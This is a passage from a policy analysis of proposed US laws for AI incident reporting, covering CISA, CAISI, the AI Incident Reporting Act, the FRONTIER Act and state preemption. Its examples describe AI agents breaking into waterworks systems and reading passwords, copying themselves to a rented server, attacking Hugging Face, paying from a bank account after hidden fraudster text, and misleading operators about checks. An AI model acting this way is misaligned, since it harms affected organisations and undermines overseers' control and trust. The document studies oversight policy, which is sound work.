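An on-call analyst would cost CAISI much less than running its own night desk. CAISI also wouldn't have to compel reports, which might preserve some of its good relations with developers. Northgate could give CISA the basic facts under a legal duty and give CAISI a fuller account, including the part about the supervisor, under a rule like the FAA's that bars using the account to impose penalties.

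The handover between agencies is the weak point. In the 2024 exercise, CISA found that participants did not have a good understanding of the federal arrangements for coordinating the response to a major cyber incident, and that they wanted simpler reporting. Adding CAISI to the process could make these problems worse. CISA and CAISI would have to agree in advance who calls whom, which reports CAISI may see and how soon, and then practise the arrangements with developers.

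A single entry point for all reports is safer than having Congress or the agencies split them by seriousness, as aviation does, with near-misses going to CAISI and serious incidents to CISA. A pilot usually knows whether she has had an accident, but Northgate learned how serious its incident was only when someone read the log. The technical side need not be difficult, since Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations, but getting those organisations to act on the reports is harder.

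CISA is also the wrong agency to lead on some incidents. A model helping a novice to grow a pathogen, for example, calls for health and law-enforcement agencies. CISA's form would need to cover such incidents, and its staff would need to know where to send the reports. Bommasani and colleagues argued that incident reports can show where no existing agency has the authority to act, and the agent that copies itself to a rented server may be such a case.

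CISA and CAISI could start much of this now by accepting voluntary reports. They could publish one address for them, agree to share what they receive and put a CAISI analyst on call. But if Northgate refused to hand over the log, CISA could not force it to without a new law, because CIRCIA's subpoena power would not apply.

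## Proposals to name a federal recipient by law

Several members of Congress have proposed laws that would make developers report AI incidents, though none had passed by early December 2026. The three main proposals would all send these reports to the Commerce Department but, as far as is publicly known, none names CAISI as the recipient.

### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his bill on 25 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

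Under the bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set thresholds for the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would then have seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that one of these things has happened:

- A model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems.
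- Someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to send them out by itself.
- A model turns out to be capable of seriously helping with cyberattacks or with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones.
- A model shows, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security or safety.
- One of these events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck prevented it.

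Commerce could add other categories by regulation and would have to require faster reports when serious harm is imminent or under way.

The bill would require Northgate to report the waterworks break-in if Commerce had designated its model. It would probably also cover both of the bookkeeping agent's payments, including the one that a fraudster's hidden text prompted. The agent gained unauthorised access to a bank account each time, and the bill applies regardless of who instigated the access. The October guidance calls for a report only on the first payment.

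The bill exempts behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in a test, as long as the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI might have tried to claim this exemption in July, because its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. But the exemption covers only behaviour "elicited solely" through such a test, and OpenAI's test did not ask the agents to break into another company.

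Moran's protections for reports are strong. Journalists could not obtain a report under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody could use it in court against the company that sent it. No federal, state or local government could use its contents to regulate or punish that company, except for breaking the reporting law itself. Evidence obtained independently of the report would remain usable.

An exception weakens the promise by letting Commerce and other agencies use a report to prevent a risk to national security. The Commerce secretary's export-control letter to Anthropic in June was a form of regulation, but he justified it as protecting national security. If a report led to a similar letter, a court would have to decide whether the exception allowed that use of the report.

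Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It could also subpoena records and fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation. The bill provides no money for this work. By July it had one sponsor and no amendments and was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). There is no clear sign that it has moved since.

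### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. In a statement from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the escape the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report a "critical safety incident" to this official within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would also have to tell a law-enforcement agency within 24 hours.

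The bill's four kinds of incident resemble California's, but the bill drops California's requirement of death or injury for breaches of a model's weights and loss of control. Northgate would therefore almost certainly have to report the agent that copied itself to a rented server. The waterworks case is less certain, because the bill does not define "loss of control". Northgate's lawyers could argue that the company never lost control of an agent it could have switched off at any time.

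Members of the public, including the plant operator, could also report incidents. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review reports from the public.

Developers above certain revenue and spending thresholds would also send the Under Secretary a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The largest would have to hire licensed outside auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and after that for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Moran's bill gives Commerce no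 comparable power to suspend a model.

The bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a combined AI package on the House floor in December. There is no clear sign that the hearing took place. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to require more incident reporting, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

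### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of certain catastrophes. These include a biological weapon, cyberattack or model escape that could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

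The 72-hour deadline applies to the evaluators, and Baker Botts mentions no deadline for the developers' reports. An evaluator who visits every few months would probably not have caught the waterworks break-in that week, and the break-in might not have met the threshold.

Under this draft, Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act without asking a judge first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this difference after the June letter. Requiring Commerce to go to a judge would make an arbitrary suspension less likely, but might take longer than an emergency allows.

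### The bill that cleared a committee

In the summer of 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a separate bill from the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, sponsored by Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, NIST would consult CISA and run a voluntary programme to collect and track AI flaws and failures. The programme would support common definitions, technical standards and a national database.

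In 2024 the committee approved an earlier version by Ross, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. According to Ross's office, it would have had NIST adapt its National Vulnerability Database to AI. Unlike the compulsory proposals, the new bill names NIST as the body in charge, but Northgate could ignore it. The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September.

### Bills on testing and on CAISI itself

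Other proposals would strengthen CAISI or make testing compulsory, which would not by itself tell the government about incidents.

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law. The Science Committee approved it at the same session as Ross's bill, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise more than the bill's $20 million, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, Transformer reported. The bill would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. It would make CAISI more secure and give it a little more money, but would not create any new duty for developers to report to it.

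The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June and later split into separate bills. It would have given CAISI $100 million, moved it out of NIST but kept it within Commerce, and put it in charge of licensing auditors. The auditors would have reported to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft also required reports of critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act took over that requirement.

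The FRONTIER Act, written in July, gives the new Under Secretary the job of licensing auditors. Its sections on definitions and reporting do not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary might take over CAISI, borrow its staff or set up a separate office.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make testing before release compulsory and assign it to the NSA, while Commerce would write the rules. The NSA would have up to 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk. The bill is before two House committees. Northgate's agent broke into the waterworks during training, when the NSA might not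 yet have seen it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a testing process led by NIST. Another bill, described by Biometric Update, calls for testing models at the Energy Department. It uses the term "adverse AI incidents" for dangers that the tests should look for in advance.

In the table below, a dash marks a point that the bill texts and summaries cited above do not settle.

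| Proposal | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality | Penalty | Money | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Evading control, threats to weights, dangerous abilities, some near-misses | 7 days, or sooner if harm is imminent | Exempt from public requests; barred from use in court against the developer | Up to $2 million a day | None | No general override |
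| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Breach of weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger | Access only for staff who need it; state attorneys general may opt in | Up to $1 million a day | Fees to cover the developer register | Overrides state rules on incident reporting, audits and transparency |
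| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Major incidents; imminent risks found by evaluators | 72 hours for evaluators | — | — | — | Overrides some laws |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | NIST | AI flaws and failures, reported by choice | — | — | None for staying silent | — | — |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No new reports described | — | — | — | — | $20 million for CAISI | — |
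| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI for audits | Audits; critical safety incidents | — | — | — | $100 million for CAISI | Three-year override |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, for access to models | Release or substantial modification of a model | Review of 30 days, plus up to 30 | — | Release can depend on making changes | — | — |

### The reporting bills against the eight functions

The four reporting proposals unevenly cover the eight functions of a receiver. Many entries for Anthropic's draft are "Unclear" because the company has not published the text.

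| Function | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Ross's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Definition with a threshold | Partly; the list is broad | Partly; "loss of control" is undefined | Partly | Partly; the programme would support common definitions |
| Channel with a deadline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly; a programme, but no compulsory deadline |
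| Legal protection | Yes, with an exception for security | Partly; confidential, but not barred from court | Unclear | Unclear |
| Staff who triage | No provision | Partly; an official must review reports, with no dedicated money | Unclear | Unclear |
| Power to ask for more | Yes, including subpoenas | Partly, through regulations and access to audits | Unclear | No power described |
| Route to agencies able to act | Partly; sharing is optional | Partly; Commerce can suspend a model | Partly; Commerce can go to court | Partly; NIST consults CISA |
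| Lessons returned | No provision | Partly; annual anonymous summaries from 2028 | Unclear | Partly; a national database |

Moran's bill is strongest on the steps that get a candid report from Northgate to Commerce. The secretary "may" then share the report with other agencies, but nothing requires him to call the nine plants whose passwords the agent had read. The FRONTIER Act has more provisions for stopping a dangerous model, but those would not help the plants either, since they need new passwords whether or not Northgate's model keeps running.

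None of the proposals clearly provides staff to read reports at night or requires a warning to other developers within days. Congress could add both in a few lines by requiring Commerce to forward urgent reports to CISA within a day and by funding analysts to work at night.

### What "Commerce" would mean in practice

A secretary who received reports under Moran's bill could pass them to CAISI's testers or to investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Northgate would probably write more freely to the testers, even though the legal protections would be the same.

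The FRONTIER Act specifies who receives the reports, but it leaves the new Under Secretary dependent on the secretary, who appoints them. In an emergency, the secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can suspend a model, or decline to, without the Under Secretary's agreement. If lawmakers want CAISI's expertise, they would be wise to name it as the analyst in the statute, because a later secretary could otherwise remove it from the process with a memo.

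### Where the administration, developers and lawmakers stand

The Trump administration has long wanted a single, light federal standard for AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By June, the administration did not seem to have sued any state over its AI law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

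The White House also opposed a Utah bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It called the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill contained other duties, so the White House may not have objected to incident reporting in particular. Its opposition also came before the summer's break-ins, after which the president's AI task force began to consider mandatory reporting. It is unclear whether the administration would now accept a federal reporting duty.

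Developers are more open to a law than their reputation suggests. Anthropic's draft includes mandatory reporting, and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's audience in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The industry's main condition is a uniform rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states.

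Support comes from lawmakers in both parties. Moran, a conservative Republican, says he wants AI to flourish, "but not without accountability", as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). By November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework under which developers would promptly report incidents such as the loss of control of an agent or the failure of a critical safeguard.

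This support had not led to votes by the autumn. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. That month senators were also working on three more drastic measures, including a mandatory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but expected none to advance soon, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

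### Burden and too many reports

A company might have to report the same incident to several authorities, each with its own form and deadline. If Northgate's agent steals a password on a Monday, the company could owe reports to Commerce, CISA and a state office by the following Monday, while its engineers are still trying to contain the damage. Moran's bill would require Commerce to minimise duplication and accept incomplete first reports. The simplest remedy would be to let one report satisfy every federal agency. Both bills also focus on the most advanced models, whose developers can afford staff to file reports.

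The number of reports is a more serious problem, at least under Moran's bill. Its first category covers any attempt to deceive an operator, however trivial. Suppose Northgate's agents carry out 100,000 ordinary tasks a week and mislead their operators in one task in 1,000, usually by claiming to have checked something they had not. Northgate would then have 100 reportable events a week, and the agency receiving the reports would have to pick out the waterworks break-in from among them.

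Commerce could reduce the number of reports by accepting a weekly summary of minor cases, which would still meet the seven-day deadline, and asking for immediate reports of any entry into an outside system. The FRONTIER Act's shorter list would also produce fewer reports, but under it Northgate might not report the waterworks break-in. A definition that names unauthorised entry and self-copying would be better than either.

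### Leaks

Reports of AI incidents would contain details useful to an attacker, such as which passwords an agent found or how it got past a safeguard. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Moran's bill would have Commerce alert ten people in Congress, each with staff, and the FRONTIER Act would let every state's attorney general request the reports. A leak is a realistic worry, since a CISA contractor put some of that agency's keys on a public website.

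Both bills require officials to protect what they receive. Moran's bill asks Commerce only to "inform" the congressional leaders about a report, so the department could leave out the passwords when telling them that an agent had entered ten waterworks' files. The FRONTIER Act could similarly give states a summary first. The bill expressly exempts auditors' reports from public requests, but its section on incidents does not do the same for incident reports. Adding that exemption would also help.

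Secrecy also has a drawback. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew only part of what had happened, and a recipient that shared nothing would not have helped them combine what they knew.

### Whether federal law should override the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning incident reports, audits and transparency about catastrophic risks. Its official summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

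Schruers argues that conflicting definitions would leave companies unsure what to do and could drive smaller ones out of some states. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it provides little evidence about the cost of filing a few incident reports.

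Opponents fear that a weak federal rule would prevent any state from writing a better one. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

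On incident reports alone, the FRONTIER Act's definition is stronger than California's, because a developer would not have to wait for an injury before reporting. States that opted in would also see the reports and could sue developers that hid incidents. Replacing the state duties would therefore improve reporting at first, but it could leave gaps later if agents start causing incidents that the definition misses and Congress takes years to amend it.

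On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would replace the override with a federal minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center favours a similar approach, in which Congress matches the strongest state protections and courts resolve any direct conflicts. Companies could still face several reporting deadlines under a federal minimum, though states could reduce the burden by accepting a copy of the federal report, perhaps with a page of additions.

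### What the new Congress changes

Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes, so Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act has a much better chance of reaching the floor than it did under Johnson.

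Democrats have not settled who would lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. A bipartisan group of House members, with Moran among its leaders, has also formed an AI caucus that plans to look into the causes of incidents as they happen. It will rely on members' contacts in industry and government, which suggests that Congress can expect to hear little through official channels.

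The new chairs can learn about incidents without passing a law, because House and Senate committees can subpoena companies. A committee could demand a list of every control incident Northgate recorded in 2026. But it would get the list months late, and members looking for a public confrontation may not protect a company's technical secrets well.

A reporting law would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, the override would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Large majorities on AI are possible, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI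 laws from a budget bill. But that vote preserved the states' powers and created no duty for developers.

Whether Trump would veto a bill may depend more on how it treats state law than on its incident reporting rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have given the administration much of the national uniformity it wants, but Trahan's rewrite removes most of it. Democrats could add a reporting duty to a bill Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, or offer a narrow override of state law in exchange for his signature. They could also pass something like Moran's bill on its own. With a Republican author and no general override of state law, it would avoid the hardest dispute, but Commerce would still have to find the money to pay people to read the reports.
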